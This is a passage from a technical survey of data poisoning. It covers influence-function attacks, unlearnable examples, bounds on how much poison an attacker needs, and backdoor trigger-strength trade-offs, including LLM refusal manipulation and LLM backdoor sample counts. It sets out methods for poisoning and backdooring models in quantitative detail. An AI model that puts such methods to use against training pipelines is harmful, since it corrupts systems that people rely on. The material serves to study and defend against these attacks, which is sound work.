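The derivation assumes that the training loss is convex and that training reaches its single minimum. The loss of a deep network has many minima, with flat or uneven regions around them, and training often stops before reaching any of them. Koh and Liang tested the underlying method by removing single training examples and retraining. The predicted changes closely matched the actual ones for logistic regression. For a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was still 0.86, although training had not converged and they had to add an artificial curvature term to make H usable.

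Rosser and colleagues used a faster approximation of H to attack a small image classifier trained on 45,000 images. For each target, they altered 100 training images, chosen by how strongly a change in an image's weight would affect the target, then repeated the last of ten training passes. The probability of the attacker's chosen class rose in all 2,000 trials, and the model predicted that class in 37% of trials, up from 10%. The attack was weaker on small language models, where the estimates were less accurate, and it mainly strengthened behaviour the model already showed. When a model was very confident, the attack moved its probabilities in the intended direction but did not change its answer.

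The results for larger language models are more discouraging. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied four models with about one to seven billion parameters. They used a first-order estimate to find the training examples that should most affect a model's tendency to decline unanswerable questions. They then deleted these examples or doubled their weight, the interventions closest to what the estimate describes. The effects were unstable and sometimes opposite to what the estimate predicted, and varying the weight produced no consistent pattern.

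But when Luo and colleagues instead rewrote the answers in the same examples, the model's behaviour changed strongly in the intended direction, and more than when they rewrote randomly chosen examples. The estimate can therefore still help an attacker choose which samples to alter, even where it fails to predict the effect of small changes. However, rewriting answers changes a few samples by a large amount, so we can infer little from this result about attacks under a tight magnitude constraint.

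### How unlearnable examples work

The most damaging attacks under a magnitude constraint change what the network learns from the start of training, rather than nudging an already trained model away from its minimum. Unlearnable examples can reduce a network's accuracy to chance by changing each pixel value in every training image by at most 8/255. They add a faint cue to each image that reveals its label. The network learns to rely on the cue instead of the content, so it fails on new images, which lack the cue.

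*SoK* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes three ways to create these cues: perturbations that minimise a model's error, perturbations that maximise it, and hand-designed shortcuts such as blurring, which need no gradients. Recent papers largely agree on why the cues work. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026) attributes the effect to networks' tendency to learn simpler features first. According to *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026), the perturbations make the training loss fall faster when a network learns the false cue than when it learns meaningful features. Once the cue alone gives the right label for nearly every training image, the loss is close to zero, so further training does little to teach the network anything else.

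Such a cue is easy to hide in data with many dimensions. In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) gave each class a random pattern that raised or lowered every number in an image by r. A linear classifier can score how closely an image matches each pattern. In an image with d numbers, the score for the pattern it carries grows in proportion to d, while chance matches with the image's content grow only with √d. The paper proves that, as dr² grows, the probability approaches 1 that the classes are linearly separable, meaning that a linear classifier can sort every training image correctly.

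For small images with r = 8/255, dr² is only about 3, the square of the distance 1.74. For 50,000 images in ten classes, the theorem guarantees nothing until dr² reaches about 250. In practice, the patterns worked far better than the theorem guarantees. Using only the patterns, a linear classifier sorted 49,963 of the 50,000 images (99.9%) in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, into the right classes. The best of the linear classifiers trained on the clean images got 46.5% right.

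Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, built an attack using only a linear classifier. They trained the classifier on the clean images, then adjusted each perturbation, within 8/255, so that the classifier could predict the label from the perturbation but learn little from the rest of the image. This took 41 seconds for CIFAR-10, compared with 15 hours for one older method. A standard network, ResNet-18, reached 92% accuracy when trained on clean images but only 13% when trained on the altered ones, where guessing would give 10%.

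To check what the network had learned, Liu and colleagues moved perturbations onto other images. The network gave the perturbation's label in 96% of cases, whatever the image showed. Networks trained on several older kinds of unlearnable examples also followed the perturbation, but for one method they did so in only 18% of cases, so not every attack plants a cue that works independently of the image. Experiments that damage the cue support the same explanation. With the original error-minimising method, a network trained on the altered images in colour reached about 25% accuracy, but converting them to greyscale during training raised this to 89%, because the network could learn the content once the colour cue was gone.

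Liu and colleagues propose that unlearnable examples generally make a network behave more like a linear model, which would limit its ability to learn complex content. They measured this indirectly through the network's vulnerability to a one-step attack on test images, which works best against nearly linear models. All eight methods in their main comparison increased that vulnerability. The result fits the proposal but does not prove it, since a network can be vulnerable to such attacks for other reasons.

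A network learns the cue instead of the content only if the cue is easier to learn, which depends on the network's earlier training. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) started from a ResNet-18 pretrained on a large collection of other photographs. Trained further on clean CIFAR-10 images, it reached 84% accuracy. Trained instead on images altered with the original error-minimising method, it still reached 62%. It reached 83% with another method, but only 23% with a third. As the researchers replaced more of the pretrained layers with randomly initialised ones, accuracy on new images fell and the protection returned.

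The same paper introduces an attack that restores the protection with changes still capped at 8/255, reducing accuracy to 14%. The attack simulates training on images that carry their own class's pattern, then adjusts the patterns so that an image carrying another class's pattern receives that other class's label. Each pattern must therefore override content the network can already recognise, not just be easier to learn. All these attacks need to alter nearly the whole training set, because a network can still learn from the clean images that remain.

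## The best attack when a few samples may be anything

The same expansion around a trained minimum that gave the best small changes also gives the best attack under a volume constraint. The attacker looks for the place in the allowed domain where a new sample would do the most harm, which depends on the domain and the loss as much as on the number of samples.

### The pull of one sample

Suppose the attacker adds one sample z to the training set of a model at the minimum θ. The slope at θ becomes (1/N)∇ℓ(z; θ), where ℓ is the loss on that sample alone and ∇ℓ its gradient with respect to the parameters. As before, retraining cancels the slope by moving the parameters, here by about −(1/N)H⁻¹∇ℓ(z; θ). Without the factor 1/N, this shift is called the influence of the sample. The attacker's score changes by

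J(θ′) − J(θ) ≈ (1/N) p(z), where p(z) = −gᵀH⁻¹∇ℓ(z; θ).

The number p(z) is the sample's pull towards the attacker's goal. The two constraints are related through p, because the sensitivity aᵢ of an existing sample is the rate at which p changes as that sample's input moves. Under a magnitude constraint, the attacker raises p a little for every sample by moving its input a distance r. Under a volume constraint, the attacker looks for the point of the allowed domain where p is highest and puts samples there.

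With k added samples, the first-order gain is k/N times the highest pull, or about π times the highest pull when k is small. The attacker can put every poisoned sample at the same point. An attacker who replaces clean samples also removes their pull. Because θ is a minimum, the pulls of all the clean samples sum to zero, so the attacker does best to remove those with the most negative pull.

For a linear model, the gradient on a sample is its input x multiplied by the rate at which the loss changes with the prediction. Under squared error, this rate is proportional to the error, which grows as the point moves outwards, so the maximum pull grows with the square of the domain's width. The losses most used for linear classifiers are the hinge loss, which is zero for points that the model classifies correctly with some margin and rises linearly for the others, and the logistic loss, which is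 a smoothed version of it. For a badly misclassified point, both losses change at a nearly constant rate, so the maximum pull grows only in proportion to the width.

### One point or a hundred

In the 100-point data set, an attacker who wants to lower the slope from 1 gets a pull of p = x(x − y) from a new point (x, y). At (10, −10) the pull is 200, so the first-order estimate says that a single such point lowers the slope by 2, from 1 to −1. The actual slope is

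(100 − 100) / (100 + 100) = 0.

The estimate overshoots because the new point also doubles Σx², which makes the loss curve more steeply and holds the slope back.

If no coordinate may exceed 1 in size, the best point is (1, −1), with a pull of only 2. After k such additions the slope is (100 − k)/(100 + k), so the attacker needs 100 points to bring it to zero. More generally, the slope reaches zero when the products xy of the added points sum to −100. The corner (R, −R) of the allowed square does this with the fewest points:

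| Largest allowed coordinate R | Highest pull | Added points needed for slope 0 | Poisoned share π |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100 | 50% |
| 2 | 8 | 25 | 20% |
| 5 | 50 | 4 | 3.8% |
| 10 | 200 | 1 | 1.0% |

An attacker who replaces points at (1, 1) with points at (1, −1) needs to replace only 50, since each replacement also removes a clean point. The poisoned share is again 50%.

Changing the loss has an equally large effect. Suppose the defender minimises the sum of the absolute errors |y − wx| instead of their squares. Lowering the slope from 1 then raises the loss by 1 per unit of slope at each clean point, or 100 in total, and reduces it by 10 per unit at each poisoned point at (10, −10). Nine poisoned points therefore leave the slope at exactly 1. With ten, every slope from −1 to 1 fits equally well, and with eleven the slope falls to −1. Under squared error, a single such point brought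 the slope to zero.

### When a filter sets the domain

The idea of bounding the damage by the poisoned share times the worst that one allowed point can do goes back to Steinhardt and colleagues, whose defender discards every sample outside a feasible set F and trains on the rest. Their bound takes three steps:

1. If the training set is large and the model is not too flexible, the loss on new data is close to the average loss on the clean training data.
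2. Losses are never negative, so including the poisoned samples can only raise the total.
3. Training minimises that total, so the trained model's total is no higher than that of any other model θ.

It follows that, for every choice of θ,

loss after the attack ≲ (clean loss of θ) + (k/N) × (highest loss of θ on any point in F).

The defender can pick the θ that makes the right-hand side smallest. The argument also assumes that the filter removes few important clean samples.

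To find this θ, Steinhardt and colleagues repeatedly find the allowed point on which the current model has the highest loss, then adjust the model to reduce its loss on the clean data and on that point. Together, these points form an attack. For convex losses, the gap between the bound and the training loss that this attack causes shrinks towards zero on large data sets. On MNIST 1–7, a set of handwritten 1s and 7s, most of the attack's points lay near a single spot on the edge of F, much as the first-order analysis predicts.

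The experiments used linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss, called support vector machines (SVMs). The filter removed points too far from the centre of their class, measured both in a straight line and along the line joining the two centres. It used the true centres, which a real defender would not know. With added poison equal to 30% of the clean data, none of the attacks tested raised the test error above 4% on MNIST 1–7 or on Dogfish, the dog and fish photographs that Koh and Liang also used. Subject to its approximations, the bound guaranteed a test error of at most 7% on MNIST 1–7 and 10% on Dogfish.

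The same filter was much less effective on text. On IMDB, a set of 25,000 reviews, adding only 3% poisoned data raised the test error from 12% to 23%. Each input records which of 89,527 words a review contains, and most of these words are only weakly related to whether the review is favourable. Each such word gives the attacker another direction in which to move a poisoned review without moving the two classes further apart.

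If the defender estimates the class centres from the poisoned data, the attacker can also change the feasible set. In MNIST 1–7, poisoned points pulled a class centre towards them, which rotated the filter's boundary so that it accepted poisoned points far outside the original feasible set. At 30% added poison, the test error rose to 40%, ten times the highest error with true centres. On Dogfish it reached 22%. At 5% or less, the bound still showed MNIST 1–7 to be safe. In a follow-up, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) designed three attacks that evade a wide range of filters, including ones based on nearest neighbours and on training loss. Adding 3% poisoned data raised the error of a spam classifier trained on Enron emails from 3% to 24%.

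### Why some data sets resist

These differences between data sets remain even without a filter. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, ran four leading attacks on linear classifiers, each time adding poison equal to 3% of the clean data. The attacks performed similarly on any one data set, but the damage varied more than tenfold between data sets. They studied what an optimal attack would do to find out whether the resistant data sets were safe or the attacks were weak.

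They proved that under mild conditions an optimal attacker loses nothing by using the full allowance of samples. One sufficient condition is that all the clean data lie within the allowed domain. If the best attack needs fewer samples than the limit, the attacker can fill the remainder with samples drawn from the already poisoned mixture. This scales every part of the training loss equally, so its minimum stays where it was. An attack that weakens as its allowance grows therefore cannot be optimal, which gives a simple check on real attacks. Several attacks on the Enron emails failed this check.

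Suya and colleagues derived the optimal attack exactly for one simple case. The inputs are single numbers from two equally common classes, each following a bell curve with the same spread. The defender uses the hinge loss to train a classifier consisting of a cut-off and a choice of which side counts as positive. If poisoned inputs must lie between −u and u, the optimal attack places all of them at the two ends, labelled positive at −u and negative at u. Moving a misclassified point outwards doesn't increase its influence on the cut-off, but it does increase the loss that the defender could avoid by swapping the two sides.

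For example, suppose the class centres are at −2 and 2, the spread is 1, and the added poison equals 3% of the clean data. The clean classifier errs on 2.28% of inputs. If u is below about 96, the attacker can only shift the cut-off by 0.12, which raises the error to 2.36%. Above that threshold, placing half the poison at each end gives the defender a lower training loss if it swaps the sides, and the error jumps to 97.7%. The jump is abrupt because the theorem fixes the size of the classifier's weight. When Suya and colleagues let the weight vary in simulations, the error rose gradually as the domain widened.

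For data with many dimensions, they proved a bound similar to that of Steinhardt and colleagues. The error after an optimal attack is at most the clean loss plus k/N times the loss at a distance they call the projected constraint size. This is the width of the allowed domain along the direction the clean classifier uses to separate the classes. Widening the domain in other directions does not raise the bound. The clean loss is low when the classes lie far apart along that direction and vary little.

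Two ratios summarise these properties: the separation of the classes divided by their spread, and the same separation divided by the projected constraint size. High values of both should make a data set resistant. For SVMs, Suya and colleagues found:

| Data set | Clean error | Added error, in points | Separation / spread | Separation / domain size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1–7 | 1.2% | 2.4 | 6.25 | 0.23 |
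| Adult (census records) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 | 0.33 |
| MNIST 4–9 | 4.3% | 6.6 | 4.44 | 0.14 |
| Dogfish | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 | 0.05 |
| Enron | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 | 0.01 |

They computed the ratios on test points that the clean model classifies correctly. On Adult, the clean classifier has a high error, but poisoning adds little to it, so a high error before the attack does not imply vulnerability.

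Suya and colleagues also varied the domain's size directly, because a correlation across a few data sets cannot show that it causes the damage. They kept the clean MNIST 1–7 images unchanged and let the poisoned ones use pixel values from 0 to c instead of 0 to 1. In one run, the added error rose from 2.2 points at c = 1 to 3.1 at c = 2 and 4.4 at c = 3. A longer run gave 2.4, 3.6 and 4.9 points for the same values, then 7.8 at c = 5 and 15.6 at c = 10. They do not state the poisoned share for either run, but the longer run's first figure matches their result at their standard setting of 3% of the clean data, or 2.9% of the final training set. The error grows roughly steadily with c, as one would expect from the hinge loss. A real attacker could not submit images with pixel values above 1, which are invalid, but the test isolates the effect of the domain's size.

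Filters weaken the attack. On Enron, a filter like that of Steinhardt and colleagues raised the ratio of separation to domain size from 0.01 to 0.11 and cut the added error from 31.9 to 25.6 points. The attack still did great damage because the ratio of separation to spread was 1.18 after filtering. On MNIST 1–7, where the classes are well separated, the filter cut the added error from 7.7 points to 1.0 at 10% poison.

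The bounds leave a wide range for the error that the best possible attack could cause. On MNIST 1–7 with 3% poison and no filter, Suya and colleagues could guarantee only that the error stays below about 20%, while the best known attack reached 3.6%. A stronger attack may exist, or the bound may be loose.

### A minimum share for each target model

An attacker can also decide in advance which parameters the trained model should have, then look for poison that produces them. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, an earlier version of their paper on model-targeted attacks, asked how much poison this takes. Training can settle at the target only if the average gradient there is zero:

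(1 − π)G + πP = 0,

where G is the average gradient of the clean samples at the target and P that of the poisoned ones. The poisoned gradients must cancel the clean ones. At π = 3%, P must point the opposite way from G and be about 32 times as large, so the attack is possible only if some allowed samples have gradients that large.

Least squares has no minimum share because a sample's gradient can be as large as the attacker likes in any direction. Logistic regression does have one. Label the classes −1 and 1, and let w be the target's weights. Each sample that the target classifies correctly pushes the weights outwards, towards greater confidence, and each one that it gets wrong pushes them inwards. The clean samples, many of which a harmful target gets wrong, push inwards with an average strength c = w·G. A poisoned sample pushes outwards with strength t/(1 + eᵗ), where t = y(w·x) measures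 how confidently the target classifies it correctly. This strength peaks at about 0.278, near t = 1.28, because a model that is already almost certain gains little from more confidence. The attacker therefore needs

k/N ≥ c/0.278 ≈ 3.6c.

In the 100-point data set, the number of points the attacker must add depends heavily on the target weight. If the labels are treated as classes, any negative weight misclassifies every clean point. For the target w = −1, c is 0.731, and the attacker must add 263 points, or 72% of the resulting data set. For w = −0.1, c is only 0.052, and 19 points are enough if they may lie about 13 from the origin. With an unlimited domain, the attacker can choose a target still closer to zero and reverse every prediction with a single point more than 100 from the origin. The threshold thus rules out particular parameters, but it protects the model's accuracy only if every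 harmful set of parameters has a high threshold or needs points outside the domain.

For neural networks, the threshold is necessary but may not be sufficient. Lu and colleagues first damaged trained models by overwriting their parameters, then used the results as targets. Their gradient-cancelling attack starts from copies of clean images and adjusts the pixel values until the poisoned gradients nearly cancel the clean ones at the target. The table gives the loss of accuracy in percentage points after retraining, with the amount of poison relative to the clean data:

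| Model and data | Target's loss of accuracy | Estimated threshold | 3% added | 10% added | 100% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 70.9 | 115% | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 24.8 | 98% | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 21.7 | 129% | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 |

Reaching the targets takes about as much poisoned data as clean data. But much of the damage appears with far less poison than the threshold, because training can end at some other model that is also poor. The thresholds are estimates, because Lu and colleagues used the two-class formula for all these models. It predicted the results better than the proven multi-class minimum, which is about a quarter as large for ten classes.

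These attacks also used pixel values outside the range of the clean images. When Lu and colleagues clipped the poison to that range, the damage to logistic regression fell from 22.8 points to 11.3 at 3%, and from 63.8 to 26.8 at 10%. The damage to the convolutional network at 3% fell from 9.6 points to 5.9. With the volume and the target fixed, clipping removed about 40% to 60% of the damage.

### Predicting which test inputs are hard to attack

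The threshold also applies to targeted attacks. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, used it to predict, without running any attack, which inputs are hard to attack. They take a clean model and find the smallest single gradient step that makes it assign the attacker's chosen label to the input. The model after this step is the target, and the formula gives the minimum poisoned share needed to reach it.

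Xu and colleagues compared these predictions with real attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The attacks could alter 1% of the training images, but only imperceptibly and without making any labels incorrect. The threshold still applies under these limits, because if an attack can't succeed with a given share of arbitrary samples, it can't succeed with the same share of restricted ones. For each of the ten true classes, they compared the wrong label that was easiest to induce with the one that was hardest. The average threshold was lower for the easier label in eight of the ten classes. For example, the threshold for planes was 0.19% for the easiest label, where attacks succeeded 74% of the time, and 0.24% for the hardest, where they succeeded 57% of the time.

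The average thresholds were all between 0.04% and 0.34%, well below the 1% that the attacker had, so too small a share cannot explain most of the failures. The threshold helps to rank labels by difficulty, but it is far from the amount of poison an attack needs, and it varied so much between images that many individual predictions will be wrong.

A simpler measure, which needs no threshold, is how often a model classifies the input correctly during clean training. Xu and colleagues averaged this over 40 training passes in each of 100 runs. Attacks succeeded 47% of the time for the 50 plane images with the highest scores, compared with 94% for the 50 with the lowest. The gap probably overstates the effect of poisoning, because clean models already gave the attacker's label to some of the low-scoring images. For dog images, the scores mattered little when 1% of the data was poisoned, with attacks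 succeeding on 96% of the high-scoring group and 99% of the low-scoring group. At 0.1%, the rates were 26% and 66%. On TinyImageNet, which has only 500 training images per class, the scores did not predict success reliably.

### How few substitutions can be enough

All of these results concern particular models or attacks. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved a result for any deterministic training procedure, meaning one that always produces the same model from the same data. Suppose that training on N independently drawn clean samples yields a model that gets a chosen test input wrong with probability q. The probability is over the random draw of the data. An attacker who sees the whole training set can then raise the probability of failure to at least 1 − γ by replacing at most

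√(N ln(1/(qγ)))

samples, and every replacement can carry a correct label. Raising a failure rate from 1% to 99% takes at most 303 replacements among 10,000 samples, or 3%, and 3,035 among a million, or 0.3%. The same holds for other failures, such as a model whose overall error exceeds some limit.

The proof relies on concentration of measure. Take any collection of lists of N independent draws that isn't extremely improbable. When N is large, almost every list can be turned into one in the collection by substituting at most a few multiples of √N draws. For example, in 10,000 tosses of a fair coin, the 1% of outcomes with the most heads have at least about 5,116. A typical outcome has 5,000, so changing 116 tails to heads is enough to reach that group, and changing 233 is enough for 99% of all outcomes. In the same way, an attacker can turn an ordinary training set into one of the unlucky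 sets that would have led to a bad model even without an attack.

If no possible set of correctly labelled data causes the failure, q is zero and the theorem does not guarantee that an attack will succeed. But a rare failure is only slightly harder to cause than a common one. If q falls from one in a hundred to one in a million, the number of replacements among 10,000 samples rises only from 303 to 429.

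The theorem proves that suitable replacements exist but gives no efficient way to find them. It also assumes the attacker sees all the data before choosing. In earlier attacks by the same researchers, the attacker had to decide about each sample without knowing the later ones, and tampering with a share π of the data raised the error only by an amount proportional to π. Neural networks usually start from random parameters, so their training isn't deterministic. The theorem still applies to them if failure is defined as a property of the training set, such as more than half of the training runs on it producing a bad model.

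## Trigger strength against number of poisoned samples in backdoor attacks

In a backdoor attack, a stronger trigger gives each poisoned sample more influence during training and later pushes triggered inputs further in the direction the model has learned to react to. Because of these two effects, the attacker can use a stronger trigger to make up for fewer poisoned samples, and at a better rate than in the small-change attacks described earlier. In those attacks, the gain grew with r times k, so halving one meant doubling the other to keep the same gain.

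### The budget curve

Seddik and Seddik describe the trade-off between trigger strength and the number of poisoned samples with a budget curve. For each poisoned share π, the curve gives the smallest trigger strength α that reaches a chosen attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs that the model puts in the attacker's class. A small π makes the poisoned samples harder to find, and a small α makes the trigger harder to see. The shape of the curve determines how much the attacker must increase one to reduce the other.

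They derive the curve for a model simple enough to solve exactly. The clean data form two equally large classes, each a bell-shaped cloud in many dimensions, with centres at μ and −μ and the same spread (a "Gaussian mixture"). The attacker takes some samples from one class, the source class, moves each of them a distance α in a fixed direction v, and gives them the other class's label. The model is a single artificial neuron with a quadratic term,

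f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + c,

and the sign of f(x) decides the class. Training sets w, β and c by least squares, with so much data that chance plays no part.

The quadratic term represents what a network can learn beyond a weighted sum of its inputs. It measures how far an input lies from zero along the direction u, in either direction. In lazy training, a network's internal features hardly move from their random starting values, and training only adjusts the weight on each feature. A random direction u in many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the trigger, so the trigger has almost no effect on the quadratic term, and the model behaves like a linear one with β = 0. In feature learning, the internal features adapt to the data, which Seddik and Seddik represent by pointing u at the trigger.

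### Why the exponents differ

In the linear model, the effect of the trigger builds up in two steps:

1. A share π of the samples lies α further out in the trigger direction, and all of these samples carry the attacker's label. This creates a correlation between the direction and the label, and least squares gives the direction a weight proportional to πα.
2. At test time, the trigger moves an input by α in the same direction. The output changes by the weight times the distance, which is proportional to πα².

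With feature learning, the same steps apply to the squared distance. The quadratic feature is about α² on the poisoned samples, so its weight β is proportional to πα². A triggered input also has a feature value of about α², so the output changes in proportion to πα⁴.

To keep the success rate constant, the attacker must keep πα² constant against the linear model and πα⁴ constant against the feature-learning one, so the budget curves are α ∝ π^(−1/2) and α ∝ π^(−1/4), respectively. Halving the trigger strength requires four times as many poisoned samples against the linear model and sixteen times as many against the feature-learning one. Cutting the number of poisoned samples a hundredfold requires a trigger ten times as strong against the linear model, but only about 3.2 times as strong against the feature-learning one.

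Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, derived the same combination, πα², for linear regression in a different way. Their clean inputs are pure noise, unrelated to the labels, and the input dimension grows with the number of samples. Without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), the average output on triggered inputs is proportional to πα²/(1 + πα²). This output grows with πα² at first and then levels off, because the poisoned samples also increase the variance of the data in the trigger direction, which limits the weight learned in that direction.

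### A worked example

Two numbers describe the geometry in Seddik and Seddik's formulas. S is the distance from the origin to each class centre, and T converts the trigger's strength into the same units, standard deviations of the data. The trigger thus moves an input by A = αT standard deviations. For a trigger unrelated to the difference between the classes, and a small poisoned share, the success rates are

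linear: Φ(−S + m · πA²/(1 + πA²))

feature learning: Φ(−S + m · πA⁴/(2 + πA⁴))

with m = (1 + 2S²)/S. Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Seddik and Seddik write these formulas with the poisoned share of the source class, which is 2π in the notation used here.

With S = 1.5 and T = 1, the clean model is right 93% of the time, and without poisoning the trigger works on 7% of inputs, which is the model's ordinary error rate. For the trigger to work 90% of the time, the fraction after m must reach 0.76. This requires πA² to be about 3.1 in the linear model and πA⁴ to be about 6.3 in the feature-learning model.

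| Poisoned share of the source class | Share of the training set, π | Strength needed, linear | Strength needed, feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 25 | 6 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 251 | 19 |

The advantage of attacking a feature-learning model grows from a factor of 4 to 13. A security audit that assumes lazy training would therefore overestimate how strong a trigger an attacker needs, especially in attacks with very few samples.

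The feature-learning figure for the larger share is somewhat too low, because the formula is exact only as π approaches zero. At a source-class share of 1%, the exact solution gives a success rate of about 80% at a trigger strength of 6 and 90% at a strength of about 7.7. At a share of 0.01%, a strength of 19 gives about 89%.

Poisoning has almost no effect on clean accuracy in either model. To first order in π, it makes one class slightly easier to classify and the other harder by the same amount, so average accuracy stays the same. A defender who checks only overall accuracy would see nothing unusual.

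Pointing u exactly at the trigger is an idealisation. When Seddik and Seddik trained u along with everything else at a source-class share of 10%, its overlap with the trigger reached 95% of the maximum at trigger strength 4 and 64% at strength 16. Partial overlap can be enough, because the quadratic route becomes more efficient once the overlap exceeds roughly the fourth root of the source-class share, which is 32% of the maximum at a share of 1% and 10% at a share of 0.01%. A random direction in the 3,072 dimensions of a small colour image typically has an overlap of about 2%, too little for the quadratic term to matter at either share.

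Seddik and Seddik present the flatter curve as a possible mechanism for the finding in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that larger training sets hardly raise the number of malicious documents needed. The match is only partial, because in their model the trigger must still be about 1.8 times as strong when added clean data dilutes a fixed number of poisoned samples tenfold.

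### The ceiling on success

No trigger strength gives a 100% success rate in this model. As α grows, both formulas approach Φ((1 + S²)/S), which is 98.5% for S = 1.5. Feature learning approaches the same limit with a weaker trigger.

The ceiling comes from the squared error. Least squares fits each poisoned sample to a target of exactly −1, the value for the attacker's class, and penalises overshooting as much as falling short. With a very strong trigger, the average output on triggered inputs therefore settles at −1. The model must still use the direction that separates the clean classes, and ordinary variation in that direction spreads the outputs around −1 with a standard deviation of S/(1 + S²), or 0.46 here. About 1.5% of triggered inputs therefore end up on the wrong side of zero.

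In practice this hardly limits the attacker. The expression (1 + S²)/S is never below 2, so the ceiling is at least 97.7% however far apart the classes are. It is slightly higher when a larger share of the data is poisoned.

### Checks on image data

Seddik and Seddik tested the exponents on synthetic data and on pairs of classes from three image collections: 3s and 8s from MNIST, pullovers and coats from Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing), and ships and birds from CIFAR-10. For each pair, they estimated the class centres and the spread, then fitted the neuron to 10,000 artificial samples drawn from bell curves with those values, rather than to the images themselves. They searched for the weakest triggers that gave success rates of 60% and 90%. The resulting trigger-strength curves had slopes close to −1/2 for the linear model and −1/4 for the feature-learning one.

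They also report success rates for fixed trigger strengths. At a source-class share of 1%, these were:

| Data | Linear, α = 1 / 3 / 5 | Feature learning, α = 1 / 3 / 5 | Clean accuracy, linear | Clean accuracy, feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 8% / 14% / 33% | 8% / 30% / 70% | 93% | 93% |
| MNIST | 15% / 28% / 59% | 97% / 99% / 100% | 85% | 97% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 7% / 10% / 25% | 95% / 99% / 99% | 94% | 97% |
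| CIFAR-10 | 33% / 28% / 42% | 53% / 97% / 99% | 66% | 71–72% |

The synthetic row is the clearest comparison. In the other rows, the feature-learning model also classifies clean inputs better, by 12 points on MNIST, although the theory predicts equal clean accuracy. The two models therefore differ in more than their response to the trigger, which may partly explain the large gaps in attack success.

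The test data came from bell curves, as the theory assumes, so the fitted slopes mainly confirm the algebra. A test by Seddik and Seddik is more informative about real networks. They trained the same network lazily and with feature learning, and the feature-learning version needed a weaker trigger at every share they tried. This supports the direction of the effect but not the exponent of −1/4 for networks in general. By the argument above, a feature that grows with the cube of the distance would respond to πα⁶ and give an exponent of −1/6, so networks with richer features may have flatter curves. The tests of the neuron's exponents also covered only source-class shares from 1% to 36%, so the figures for 0.01% are extrapolations.

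### When a stronger training trigger weakens the attack

In Seddik and Seddik's model, a stronger trigger always helps the attacker. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues, 2026) found that the success rate rises with the strength of the training trigger, peaks, and then falls. The results are compatible because Seddik and Seddik raise the trigger's strength equally in training and at test time, while Flynn and colleagues hold the test trigger fixed and vary only the training trigger. Flynn and colleagues consider an attacker who can edit training images freely but is limited at test time, for example to a sticker of a certain size on a stop sign.

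Flynn and colleagues study linear classifiers on two bell-shaped classes, with π measured over the whole training set. For squared error, they show that the weight the model learns for the trigger direction has the form

aα/(b + cα²),

where a, b and c do not depend on α. The weight peaks at α = √(b/c), which for small π is proportional to 1/√π. Beyond that point, the poisoned samples lie so far out that a small weight is enough to give them the attacker's label, and moving them further out makes the necessary weight smaller still.

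Seddik and Seddik's linear model has the same peak. Its weight is proportional to πA/(1 + πA²), which is largest at A = 1/√π, or about 14 for π = 0.5%. What happens to the success rate after that depends on the test trigger. Using their exact linear formulas with S = 1.5 and T = 1 gives:

| Training strength | Success with an equally strong test trigger | Success with a test trigger of strength 14 |
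|---|---|---|
| 7 | 22% | 48% |
| 14 | 63% | 63% |
| 25 | 90% | 53% |
| 100 | 98% | 16% |

If the test trigger grows too, its greater strength more than makes up for the smaller weight. If the test trigger stays at strength 14, training with a trigger of about the same strength works best for the attacker. The feature-learning neuron's quadratic weight also peaks, but at a lower strength. It is roughly proportional to πA²/(2 + πA⁴), which is largest near A = 4.5 at the same share.

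For logistic loss, Flynn and colleagues prove that as the trigger strength α grows, the weight peaks and then shrinks towards zero at least as fast as (log α)/α. With unlimited data, the whole model returns to what it would have been if the defender had trained only on the unpoisoned samples. Under squared error, a larger share of poisoned samples raises the weight when the training trigger is weak but can lower it when the trigger is very strong.

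The same pattern appeared in a deep network. Flynn and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to distinguish planes from cars in CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training set poisoned. The trigger was a two-by-two-pixel patch in one corner. Its test strength was 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm, which shifts each of the patch's 12 colour values by about 37 on a scale from 0 to 255. As they increased the training strength from 0 to 1.5, the success rate, averaged over 25 runs, rose, peaked and then declined.

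Clean accuracy rose with the strength of the training trigger. Samples with a strong trigger are easy to separate from the rest, so they distort the boundary between the real classes less. In the theory for linear classifiers, this improves accuracy only when data are limited, because the undistorted signal is then larger relative to the noise in the learned weights. For logistic regression on the same images, that noise accounted for about a fifth of the variation in the model's output. Seddik and Seddik assumed unlimited data, which removes the noise, and found no such effect.

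An attacker can also use a weak trigger in training and a stronger one at test time. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports that a clean-label attack reached a 74% success rate on CIFAR-10 after poisoning a single training image with a trigger of strength 10/255. Raising the test trigger to 15/255 increased the rate to 96%. The budget curve for such an attack therefore has to include both strengths instead of a single α.

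### Bounds that do not depend on the model

The results so far apply to particular models. Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, derived bounds for any method that estimates the probability of each label. They measure error as the gap between the estimated probability and the correct one, where "correct" for a triggered input means certainty of the attacker's label. If the gap is measured in absolute terms, the upper bounds are

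error on clean inputs ≤ (E + h)/(1 − π)

error on triggered inputs ≤ (E + h)/π

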